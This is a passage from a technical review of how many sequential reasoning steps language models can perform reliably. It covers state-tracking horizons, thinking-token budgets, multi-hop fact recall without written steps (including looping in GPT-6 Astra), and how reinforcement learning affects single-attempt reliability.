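Chapra and colleagues suspect that the social limit comes from the design of transformers, partly because changing the prompt had little effect on it. When they told Claude to restate every agent's relations after each of 15 updates, it still solved none of the 20 problems. But it wrote only 6% more text, so it probably did not do much more checking. Giving each agent a numbered slot raised the score to four out of 20, which could be luck but does little to support the idea of a fixed limit.

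The benchmark also didn't include any dedicated reasoning models. Chapra and colleagues acknowledge this as its main limitation and say that good results from such models would weaken their explanation.

### Is there a ceiling at about 30 updates?

Guo and colleagues argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* that the way transformers use attention limits how long they can track any state exactly. In their main test, a model must turn one ordering of a list into another by swapping neighbouring items. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 swaps, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50.

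The model has to find the swaps itself, but this takes very little search. Swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order brings the list one step closer to the goal, and the grader accepted any sequence of swaps that reached it. A model using this method only has to keep track of the list.

The 50% horizons of the 12 models fell within a narrow range:

| Models | 50% horizon (swaps) |
|---|---|
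| Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | 19–20 |
| GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22–23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 | 25–27 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, o3, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini | 28–31 |

GPT-4o's horizons were also similar across the other synthetic tasks, ranging from 19 for tracing variables through a Python program to 24 for a chain of arithmetic. These tasks involve no search, so the result doesn't depend on the swapping puzzle.

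Llama-3.3-70B has a horizon six steps longer than GPT-4o's, but it solved fewer of the puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps (25% against 28%). These results are hard to reconcile, because both can be right only if Llama's accuracy fell much more steeply than GPT-4o's.

The main evidence for a ceiling comes from fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct solutions, and its accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20 swaps rose by only 0.9 percentage points. Encouraging models to reason for longer added about one point. Guo and colleagues argue that these changes should have helped more if models failed only because they had learned bad habits or stopped too early.

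This result comes from one training method on one small model, and the method can matter a great deal. On graph search, Huang, Nickell and colleagues found that a small model learned to look far ahead only when they raised the difficulty gradually. A failed attempt at fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that no training would work.

The longer runs in other studies are a bigger problem for the claim. DeepSeek-R1 had a horizon of 29 swaps, but in Sinha and colleagues' test it added more than 100 values at a stricter threshold of 80%. A running total is only one number, while the lists have up to 16 items, so this doesn't rule out a limit near 30 for the swapping puzzles. But Guo and colleagues apply their limit to exact state tracking in general, including variables in a program. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 55% after 50 updates to seven variables, which is hard to reconcile with such a general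 limit, especially since it wasn't a dedicated reasoning model.

Their own error formula leads to the same conclusion. For GPT-4o, the error rate starts at a baseline and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. If that growth were the same in every transformer, even a model with no baseline error would have a 50% horizon of only 37 steps. For GPT-5 to add 2,176 values with 80% accuracy, the growth would have to be about 10,000 times smaller, and for Claude 4 Sonnet to add 432 values with the same accuracy, about 400 times smaller. The size of the growth is therefore not a constant of the transformer design, whatever its cause.

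Guo and colleagues did not measure the limit on attention directly either. They calculated the growth by dividing a decay rate, set at 0.15, by the number of steps over which attention stays sharp, set at 150. The data determine only the ratio, so the 150 steps are an assumption. They also calculated that attention in a model of GPT-4o's likely size has far more total capacity than the puzzles require, and agreed that total capacity is not the limit.

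Another experiment tested whether the limit depended on how much text the model could take in. Cutting Llama-3.3-70B's context window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 barely changed its horizon. But the model wrote only about 1,400 tokens per puzzle on average, so most solutions still fit easily within the smaller window.

In these results, a range of models had trouble with this kind of task beyond about 20 to 30 steps. That may not be the limit for reasoning models, since o3 and o3-mini ran at only medium effort.

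### Why one model has several limits

The kind of update explains part of the difference between tasks. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), published in November, divides state tracking into four levels of difficulty:

| Kind of update | Example |
|---|---|
| Set a value once | *x* is 4 and never changes |
| Replace a value | *x* is 4, then *x* is 2 |
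| Change a value using itself | *x* becomes *x* + 5 |
| Change a value using another variable | *x* and *y* swap values |

Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the first two levels. On the other two, their accuracy fell sharply as the number of updates grew and was close to zero on the hardest problems. The open-weight models in the study, which included two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, did well only on values that never change.

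In the simplest problems with replaced values, a model only needs to find the last line that sets *x*. A thousand earlier replacements make the text longer but leave the depth at 1. When an update instead builds on the old value, as in *x* = *x* + 5, every earlier change to *x* matters. Additions can be grouped or reordered, but changing the order of swaps usually changes the result. This is consistent with the gap between R1's results on running totals and on list puzzles.

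It doesn't explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results, since both the symbolic and the grid tasks move values between positions. The individual operations in these tasks probably differed in difficulty. In a typical grid error, a model flipped the grid when it should have rotated it, which could happen on the first update.

None of the pretrained models reliably solved even the third level, which includes running totals, at every length. This is compatible with GPT-5's 2,176 additions, because the benchmark's sequences can have up to 64,000 updates. At GPT-5's implied error rate of 1 in 9,800, a model would get through 64,000 updates without a mistake only about once in 700 attempts.

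## How many thinking tokens does a given depth need?

The number of tokens needed for a given depth also depends on how much the proof branches and how much the model writes for each step. On problems 11 levels deep, Claude Opus 4.5 used about 3,500 tokens and a Qwen3 model used 16,800, though both got about equally far. A tight token limit can make a model's reliable depth look lower than it is. In the rule-chaining and graph tests, however, the strongest models usually had tokens left when they failed.

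### The minimum cost

If a model writes out a chain of *d* steps and uses *k* tokens for each, it needs about *d* × *k* tokens. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) put *k* at about 100 for logic grids. A 5×5 grid has 25 cells to fill, so it takes about 2,500 tokens, and an 8×8 grid takes about 6,400. These figures assume the model fills in each cell directly and never has to undo an entry.

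Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, found that the output length at which a model was most accurate rose with the number of steps that had to be done in sequence (an average correlation of 0.80). They tested models including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on ten kinds of problem, such as tracking shuffled objects. The best length was much less correlated with the number of different states a problem could be in (0.23). For example, checking whether a string of digits contains an even number of 1s takes one step per digit but has only two states, "even" and "odd".

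Branching and search add to the cost. The next table assumes 100 tokens per step and a model that never makes a mistake.

| Problem | Steps at depth *d* | Greatest depth within 10,000 tokens | Within 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | *d* | 100 | 200 |
| Chain with a three-step dead end to explore at every step | 4*d* | 25 | 50 |
| Proof in which every step needs two earlier ones | 2ᵈ − 1 | 6 | 7 |

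The model reasons perfectly in all three cases, so these depth limits come entirely from the token limit. Doubling the token limit doubles the depth of a chain but adds only one level to the branching proof.

The cutoff would be less sharp in practice, because a model's answers vary in length. If their lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20% of the mean, the perfect model with 10,000 tokens would finish 89% of single chains at depth 80, 50% at depth 100, 20% at depth 120 and 5% at depth 150. This gradual decline could easily be mistaken for a build-up of reasoning errors. A yes/no test can help tell the two apart if the grader counts missing answers as wrong, because accuracy then falls towards zero when the budget runs out, whereas guessing would keep it near 50%.

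ProLong's problems resemble the branching proof. Al-Negheimish and colleagues had a Prolog interpreter record its work on the questions. For provable questions, the median record grew from 63 lines at depth 4 to about 686 at depth 10 and 12,765 at depth 20, so doubling the depth from 10 to 20 multiplied the work by about 19. For unprovable questions at depth 20, the record had only 4,412 lines, because the interpreter can stop at the first condition that fails. A model that works the same way needs fewer tokens to reach a correct "no" than a correct "yes".

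### Running out, stopping early and writing without progress

A low score doesn't show whether a model ran out of tokens. Output lengths and the way each run ended are more informative:

| What happens | Output length as problems get deeper | How runs end | Effect of a higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The budget runs out | Rises until it reaches the limit | At the limit, often with no answer | More correct answers |
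| The model stops early | Levels off or falls, below the limit | With an answer | None |
| The model writes without progress | Rises, but adds few new valid deductions | Either way | Little or none |

A run that reaches the token limit may have needed more tokens, or it may have been repeating itself. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) leaves unfinished runs out of its main comparison because many of them are endless loops. Researchers can tell which happened by raising the limit or counting the new deductions in the text. The thinking version of Qwen3-4B probably did need more tokens on logic grids, where its limit was only 4,096.

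Rameshkumar and colleagues checked the recorded reason why each response on DeepRD's graphs ended. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o sometimes reached the token limit, but the reasoning models R1 and o3-mini rarely did. Average output rose with lookahead until the middle of the range, then fell even though the problems kept getting harder. The reasoning models therefore mostly stopped early. Apple's researchers had found the same behavior near the point of failure in their paper "The Illusion of Thinking".

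A mistake can shorten a model's output even when the model isn't making less effort. When R1 overlooked a link, it ruled out the branch that led to the goal and had less left to search. Extra tokens would have helped in those cases only if R1 had used them to reread the list. Stopping early also can't explain every failure. On the English version of the problems, o3 used many tokens at lookaheads of 300 and 512 and still did no better than guessing.

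In ProLong, token use changed with depth differently across models. The four models that stayed under 20,000 tokens, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote only slightly more as problems got deeper. Kimi-K2.6's output peaked around depth 16 and then fell. Qwen3.6-27B's output peaked at depths 8 to 10, then settled at about 40,000 tokens, about half of its 82,000-token limit. The two Qwen3.5 models had the same limit, and their output kept growing until many runs reached it.

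The Qwen3.5 models probably did not need a larger token budget at depth 10. The median proof at that depth has about 229 statements, so 82,000 tokens allow roughly 360 per statement, which is enough to write the proof out several times.

An example from an older model, the thinking version of Qwen3-30B, suggests that some tokens go to repeated work and unnecessary checks. On a depth-4 problem, it went through the whole proof four times before answering and repeatedly checked for negations, although the problem had none. At depth 20, the same token limit leaves only about 19 tokens per statement, so a larger budget could make a real difference.

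GPT-5.5 had the opposite problem, since its answers at depth 20 were too short to list the whole proof. Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran it only at high effort, so their results don't show whether longer reasoning would have helped.

### Deep reasoning without long output

In *ReEfBench*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how far models got and how much they wrote. They gave 25 models rule-chaining problems 3 to 11 levels deep, with invented words and 100 problems per level. A language model split each response into statements. A program then checked whether each statement followed from the premises and calculated its depth. The table shows averages at level 11.

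| Model | Tokens | Deepest valid statement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 3,500 | 10.3 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no thinking | 1,400 | 7.8 | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 16,800 | 10.5 | 51% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 3,400 | 10.0 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,700 | 9.0 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6,000 | 4.8 | 3% |

The scoring behind these accuracy figures probably required more than a correct true/false answer, since some of the 25 models got 0%, far below what guessing would give.

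Fu and colleagues conclude that deep reasoning doesn't require long output. Their conclusion is supported by Claude, which reached nearly the same depth as Qwen3-235B-Thinking with about a fifth of the tokens. Long output doesn't guarantee depth either, since the 7-billion-parameter model wrote more than Claude did with thinking on but reached less than half the depth.

But a given model might still be less accurate if it thought less. Claude's accuracy nearly doubled when it was allowed to think. The next table applies accuracy thresholds to the results at every level, with token counts averaged over all nine levels.

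| Model | Tokens | Maximum reliable depth at 90% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no thinking | 671 | 7 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 1,398 | 9 | At least 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | 658 | 6 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 932 | 10 | At least 11 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 1,731 | 8 | 9 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 6,850 | 8 | At least 11 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained four levels at the 90% threshold with 42% more tokens, while the thinking version of Qwen3 gained none with four times as many. At the 50% threshold, all three thinking versions did better, and the test was too shallow to measure their limits.

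At level 11, the gain per doubling of tokens was about 23 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9 points for Qwen3-235B. These figures are rough because each comes from only two settings, and the two Qwen3 versions differed in training as well as length. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 16,800 tokens with a limit of 24,000, so some of its runs probably hit the limit, and its 51% may be an underestimate.

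Thinking didn't always help on the deepest problems. It raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 62% to 79% at level 6, but at level 11 the model scored 4% with thinking and 11% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Changing the budget on the same problem

Comparing long answers with short ones doesn't reliably show whether thinking helps, because hard questions tend to produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) gives this as the reason wrong answers are longer on average. A better experiment changes the thinking budget and keeps the model and questions the same.

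In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) controlled the length of a model's thinking with a method called budget forcing. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 worked solutions to difficult questions. They shortened the model's thinking by inserting the marker that ends it, and lengthened it by replacing that marker with "Wait" whenever the model produced it. In one example, the model counted two *r*'s in "raspberry", then reread the word after the added "Wait" and found three.

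Budget forcing raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, from 50% to 57%, which is only two more correct answers out of 30. The gains levelled off after six extensions, and too many extensions could send the model into repetitive loops. The result shows that forced thinking can repair some mistakes, but because the test covers mathematics, it doesn't show how many extra deductive steps forced thinking makes possible.

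Gema and colleagues tested deduction more directly, using 200 logic puzzles on grids from 5×5 to 8×8. In one version, they set the thinking budget through the prompt or the model's effort setting. Several models, including Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, became more accurate with larger budgets. The trends for o3, o4-mini and some open-weight models were too noisy to show a clear direction. The results for DeepSeek-R1 are unclear because the paper's text describes a pronounced decline, while its summary table lists the trend as noisy.

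In the other version, each model chose how long to think. Gema and colleagues collected five answers to every puzzle and ranked them by length. Longer answers were less accurate, and the pattern was much more consistent than with imposed budgets. *Don't Overthink it* reports the same pattern for mathematics. The shortest answer to a question was on average 2 to 16 percentage points more accurate than a randomly chosen one, depending on the model.

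Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but it doesn't show that long thinking caused the errors. A model that makes an early mistake may run into contradictions and write more to resolve them. The puzzle answers fit this explanation. In the shortest answers, the model worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest it tested one arrangement after another and kept doubting its earlier deductions. Stopping the longest runs sooner might only have produced wrong answers with fewer tokens.

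Some models improved at these puzzles when the researchers gave them a larger budget, so the paper's introduction is too strong in saying that all models got worse with extended reasoning.

The evidence that longer thinking can reduce accuracy is stronger on a much easier task. Gema and colleagues told models that they had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits they had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without thinking, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% when the researchers imposed larger thinking budgets. The question requires almost no deduction, so the extra thinking mainly gave the model more time to work on the irrelevant numbers.

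### Is there a best length?

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *When More is Less* that accuracy first rises and then falls as a chain of thought gets longer, because short chains require difficult steps and long ones have more places to go wrong. The best length should therefore be greater for harder problems and smaller for more capable models. They found both patterns in the Qwen2.5 models on competition mathematics. The best length was about 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model.

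For the largest model, solutions of the best length were up to 40 percentage points more accurate than the longest ones. This gap probably exaggerates how much long solutions reduce accuracy. Wu and colleagues used only 30 questions per model and picked the best length after seeing the results, so luck will have made some lengths look better than they are.

Their experiment with small GPT-2 models is cleaner, because they could control how much work went into each step. The task was to add a row of numbers, and the models had learned to do it with one or several additions per step. For sums with 24 additions, accuracy depended on the number of steps as follows:

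| Steps written | Accuracy | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 99.2% |
| 6 | 95% | 99.1% |
| 8 | 94% | 99.2% |
| 12 | 89% | 99.0% |
| 24 | 68% | 98.4% |

The last column uses the constant-error formula. The easy steps in the 24-step version were the least accurate, though they should have been the most accurate if length mattered only because it gave the model more chances to make a mistake. Breaking a problem into smaller steps can also add work, which may be the reason. The model had to copy out the rest of the sum after every step, so it copied far more numbers with 24 steps than with five.

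Wu and colleagues then trained the small model with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers, and it used the five-step method increasingly often. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) uses a separate theory and also predicts that more capable models need shorter chains.

These results concern how finely a model divides its work, and they don't set an upper limit on useful thinking for a deep problem. Five steps were enough for 24 additions because the model could do about five additions in each step, and a sum ten times as long would still need more steps.

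### Comparing generations fairly

A comparison between generations needs accuracy both at equal numbers of tokens and at each model's best setting, because the gap between models can be very different in the two cases. At level 11 in ReEfBench, Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking scored 63%, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 30% with almost the same number of tokens. The thinking version of Qwen3 scored 51%, which narrows the gap from 33 points to 12. With 100 problems per model, a 12-point gap could be chance.

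The equal-token result shows how efficiently a model reasons, and the best-setting result shows how deeply it can reason. Both are needed, because the equal-token result alone, at a small budget, would be unfair to reasoning models that need more tokens, while the best-setting result alone could credit a new generation with better reasoning when it had only used ten times as many tokens. Finding the best setting requires testing several budgets, since the largest isn't always the most accurate.

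Both results are hard to interpret without knowing what share of runs hit the token limit. If a model answers 60% of problems correctly and gets the other 40% wrong before reaching the limit, a larger limit won't help, but if it ran out of tokens on those 40%, its reliable depth is still unknown.

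## How deep can models reason without writing out steps?

GPT-6 Astra can often answer questions that chain four or five known facts without writing anything first. Most earlier models manage two or three at best. Researchers measure this by making a model answer immediately, so written reasoning or a larger thinking budget can't help. The result depends only on the model's design and what it learned in training. Much of that learning comes from pretraining, but reinforcement learning also changes the parameters and could contribute.

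### Why the number of layers matters

Each layer of a transformer can use only what the layers below it have produced, so a step that needs the result of an earlier step has to happen in a higher layer. After the top layer, the model has to output a token. If it writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes input to the bottom layer, and the model can use all of its layers for the next step.

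Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* (2026) puts a number on this limit. In a standard transformer, the longest chain of basic operations between one token and the next is roughly:

layers × (4 log₂(width) + log₂(text length) + 17)

Width is the number of values the network holds for each token, and each logarithm is rounded up. A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, processing a text of 4,096 tokens, gets 32 × 77, or 2,464 operations. Doubling the number of layers doubles the total, while doubling the length of the text adds only 32 operations. Each operation combines two numbers, so recalling a fact takes many of them. Redwood Research also found that models with downloadable weights have not become much deeper in recent years.

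William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 how much written steps add in principle. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that need a fixed number of parallel rounds, however long the input is. This limit probably rules out the matrix multiplication described earlier when the sequence can be any length. If the number of tokens the model can write grows in proportion to the input length, it can track any system with a finite number of states. If that number can grow as a power of the input length, the model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

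Like the proofs about graph search, these results don't show what training produces, so only experiments can show where real models fail. Because the results concern inputs of unlimited length, they also don't rule out a model with dozens of layers chaining four or five facts.

### Chaining facts from memory

In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Each fact in the chain is a hop, so this question has two. A three-hop question asks for the state flower of the US state that was Nth to join the union, where N is Pushkin's age at death. The prompt doesn't contain the facts, so the model has to recall them as well as chain them.

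| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance, which was below 5%. At a 50% threshold, Gemini 3 Pro's maximum reliable depth is 2, and the other two models do not reach that depth.

Newer models were not always better. Without writing out steps, Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. It got 99.7% of the individual facts right, and 96.8% of the full questions when Greenblatt let it reason first, so its difficulty was in chaining the facts without written reasoning.

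The Gemini result is less certain because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply, capped the output at 20 tokens and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. The service that ran the model might still have hidden some reasoning, but Greenblatt estimated a bit less than a 10% chance that this greatly inflated the scores. Gemini's failure on four-hop questions is some evidence against such inflation, since a model using hidden reasoning should have solved many of them.

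The gap between Gemini and Opus 4 may also be due more to memory than to reasoning depth. On a set of two-hop questions about better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose to 52% and Gemini's fell to 53%.

A second set of questions measures the effect of an extra dependent step more directly. Opus 4.5 correctly added two recalled numbers, such as an age at death and an atomic number, 85.7% of the time. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, its accuracy fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. A model can recall the two numbers in parallel, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum.

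Gemini's scores on the original questions also fall faster than a constant error rate per hop predicts. If each hop after the first succeeds 60% of the time, Gemini should answer 36% of three-hop questions correctly, close to the actual 34%, and about 22% of four-hop questions, well above chance. The model may have run out of usable layers, or the four-hop questions may have been harder in other ways.

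### Filler tokens and lookup tables

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini in the table come from prompts with filler tokens, which have no useful content. Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. Without this filler, Gemini scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as the filler.

Unlike a chain of thought, filler tokens are the same for every question and carry no intermediate results. They give the model more positions for parallel computation without adding layers between the question and the answer. Since the extra tokens nearly doubled Gemini's three-hop score, the number of layers can't have been the only limit on that score.

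Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 tables that listed every possible answer at each hop, so it only had to find the matching entries. With the problem and tables repeated, it answered all the two- and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Opus 4.5 evidently has enough layers for a four-hop chain when the facts are in the prompt. On the original questions, the harder part was recalling the next fact partway through the chain.

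### Four or five hops in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, Rohan Subramani compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts. Each model gave 540 answers, with at least 20 for every prompt. Subramani instructed the models to give the answer as their first token, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any answer.

One group of questions shows the effect of adding hops to the same chain. The shortest starts with Belgrade's airport, which is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. The longer versions replace "Belgrade" with a description the model has to work out first. The table counts each dependent lookup or operation as one hop.

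| Starting point | Hops | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, for the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, for the city where Einstein was born | 6 | 20% | 0% |

At a 50% threshold, Astra's maximum reliable depth on this chain is 5, and Sol's is below 3. Based on all the prompts, Subramani estimates about four to five hops for Astra when some facts are fairly rare, and two to three for Sol. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. Neither model ever solved a cipher that Subramani included.

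The difference between the two models is too large to be luck, but the exact number of hops is less certain. Asking one question 50 times gives a precise score for that question, but not for five-hop questions in general. A single obscure fact can make even a short chain hard. Subramani wrote the questions informally and notes that some hop labels may be off by one. Many of the questions were new, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training. It may still have found shortcuts that skip some steps, though Subramani thinks this is unlikely for most of the questions.

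### Does looping explain the jump?

One possible cause is recurrent depth, or looping, in which a model runs some of its layers more than once before it outputs a token. Raschka, who writes about language model design, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model from July 2026. It runs its 22 layers twice, which gives it the depth of a 44-layer model with about half as many parameters in its layers. Another model, Ouro, runs 48 layers four times, for a total depth of 192 layers.

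The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026), published shortly before Astra's release, was the first report that the model uses this method. OpenAI has confirmed little. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, reports that the company's researchers said they had limited the use of looping, which implies that Astra uses some.

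Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's and promised more details later. Raschka points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers, without looping, would also fit that description. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning but doesn't mention looping.

According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes Astra's better answers to greater intelligence, not to looping. Subramani doesn't accept this as an explanation, because something specific must let the model recall and combine more facts in a row. Looping could do that even if the total depth has barely changed.

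Suppose a model stores the name of Belgrade's airport in its 10th layer but doesn't work out that the city is Belgrade until its 30th. An ordinary 64-layer model has by then passed the layer it needs, but a 32-layer model that runs its layers twice reaches the 10th layer again on its second pass. Real networks spread facts across layers, so the advantage of repeating layers would be less clear-cut. Still, passing the layer that holds a fact before the fact is needed would fit the trouble Opus 4.5 had recalling facts partway through a chain.

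Raschka also describes experiments from 2025 in which looping barely changed how much information a model could store but improved its results on multi-step mathematics problems. Even so, Raschka thinks better training methods and data account for most of Astra's improvement.

*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent…* (2026) estimates that Astra runs its loop three or four times. It predicts that looping will improve immediate answers more slowly than adding separate layers would, because the repeated layers share parameters and can't each learn something different. This is an intuition about reasoning in general, and chains of facts may be an exception because each step repeats the same kind of lookup.

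Extra depth alone probably can't explain the jump. Astra has at most twice GPT-4's depth, yet GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten of Greenblatt's two-hop questions right. The remaining explanations are looping and better training, and the published evidence isn't enough to separate their effects. A fair test would be to train two models of equal depth on the same data, one with looped layers and one without, and compare how many hops each could manage.

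### Two hops after a trillion tokens

All the models above had further training after pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) measured what pretraining alone achieves, using 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, most of them trained on one trillion tokens of high-quality web text.

The two-hop test consists of seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, and three more each name someone born in the same year as one of those people. The last is a question about the birth year of someone in the second group. For example, if Anna was born in 1987 and Ben was born in the same year as Anna, when was Ben born? The text contains everything the model needs, and picking one of the three years at random gives 33.3% accuracy.

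Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did clearly better than guessing, scoring about 50%, or 25% after correcting for guessing. The rest, including models with other designs, stayed within five points of chance. Most of the larger transformers' advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated text into the problem.

When the text stated the birth year directly and included nothing unrelated, the models answered correctly at least 99% of the time. Changing the subject from birth years to cities or colleges, or rewording the question, didn't improve their accuracy on two-hop questions.

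The number of layers can't explain this failure. The fine-tuned RoBERTa models of 2020 were much smaller and also wrote nothing before answering, but they solved five-step problems of the kind they were trained on. In earlier work, Allen-Zhu found that transformers with fewer than 100 million parameters could learn to chain facts if their pretraining data included plenty of examples. Ordinary web text apparently contains too few such examples for a model with 8 billion parameters to learn to do this from a trillion tokens.

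Allen-Zhu therefore recommends adding simple multi-hop questions early in pretraining, arguing that the skill is hard to teach later. Training after pretraining can work for at least some narrow tasks, however, as the graph search results for the already pretrained Qwen3-0.6B showed.

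## How much of the gain came from pretraining, written steps and reinforcement learning?

The gain in reliable depth can't be divided into fixed shares for pretraining, written steps and reinforcement learning, because their effects depend on each other. Pretraining teaches a model most of the individual steps, writing them out lets it reuse earlier results, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to get a whole chain of steps right. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning added the most depth when the training problems required chains of steps and the model could already do each step.

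### Comparing models that differ in one thing

GPT-5.5 differs from GPT-4 in size, data, training and thinking budget, so comparing them can show the total gain but not its causes. The most informative experiments start with one pretrained model and train copies of it in different ways. Comparing several sizes from one model family is the next best option, ahead of comparing unrelated models, although larger models usually also get more computation in pretraining.

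DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are the best-known released pair of models built on the same pretrained model. R1 made about a fifth as many errors as V3 on NLGraph's graph problems and could add far longer lists of numbers. But V3 had to answer the addition problems immediately, so the addition gap includes the benefit of written steps. Hou and colleagues found that this benefit can be large even without extra training. R1's training also combined reinforcement learning with fine-tuning, so even a matched test against V3 couldn't isolate the effect of either one.

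Some models have a switch that turns thinking on and off, which allows a comparison with the same size and pretraining. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B scored 63% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with thinking on and 24% with it off. Both modes use the same parameters, which reasoning training has already changed, so the gap measures the value of longer thinking rather than that of the training.

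Turning thinking off doesn't fully stop it either. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B in its "off" mode with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. On AIME 2024, Qwen3 wrote 4,677 tokens per answer, compared with 1,729 for Qwen2.5. Only Qwen3's answers contained words typical of a model checking its own work.

Thinking may add nothing on easy, shallow tasks. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Gemma4-31B did equally well with and without thinking on four simple tasks about the characters in a text, and Qwen3.6-27B did better without it when the prompt included one example.

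### Do base models already know how?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning mostly helps models find solutions they could already produce. They use pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1% on that problem, but its chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or 92%.

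Training can raise one of these numbers and lower the other. This invented example has only two problems:

| Model | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is 15 times as accurate on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B at all.

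Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with reinforcement learning and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the training problems, pass@1 reached 42.5%, so part of what the model learned was specific to those problems. The pattern was similar for other models and for tests of programming and visual mathematics. On AIME 2024, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base version had also solved.

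When a model gets hundreds of attempts at a problem, some right answers could be lucky guesses. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school-level word problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained a valid solution, so luck explains few of these successes.

Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning did better than its base model at both small and large *k*. This matters for comparisons between generations because many small "reasoning models" got their skills from a larger model's text rather than their own trial and error.

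### Why reliability on one attempt matters

Even if reinforcement learning made no new problems solvable, it could greatly increase maximum reliable depth, because that depth depends on success in single attempts. Suppose a base model solves 10% of problems with 20 steps. Under the constant-error formula, its per-step accuracy is 89.1% and its 50% horizon is 6 steps. If reinforcement learning raises its score to 60%, per-step accuracy rises to 97.5% and the horizon to 27 steps.

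Pass@256 would show no gain on those 20-step problems, because the base model would already solve nearly all of them within 256 attempts. But someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which attempts are right without a proof checker or a similar tool.

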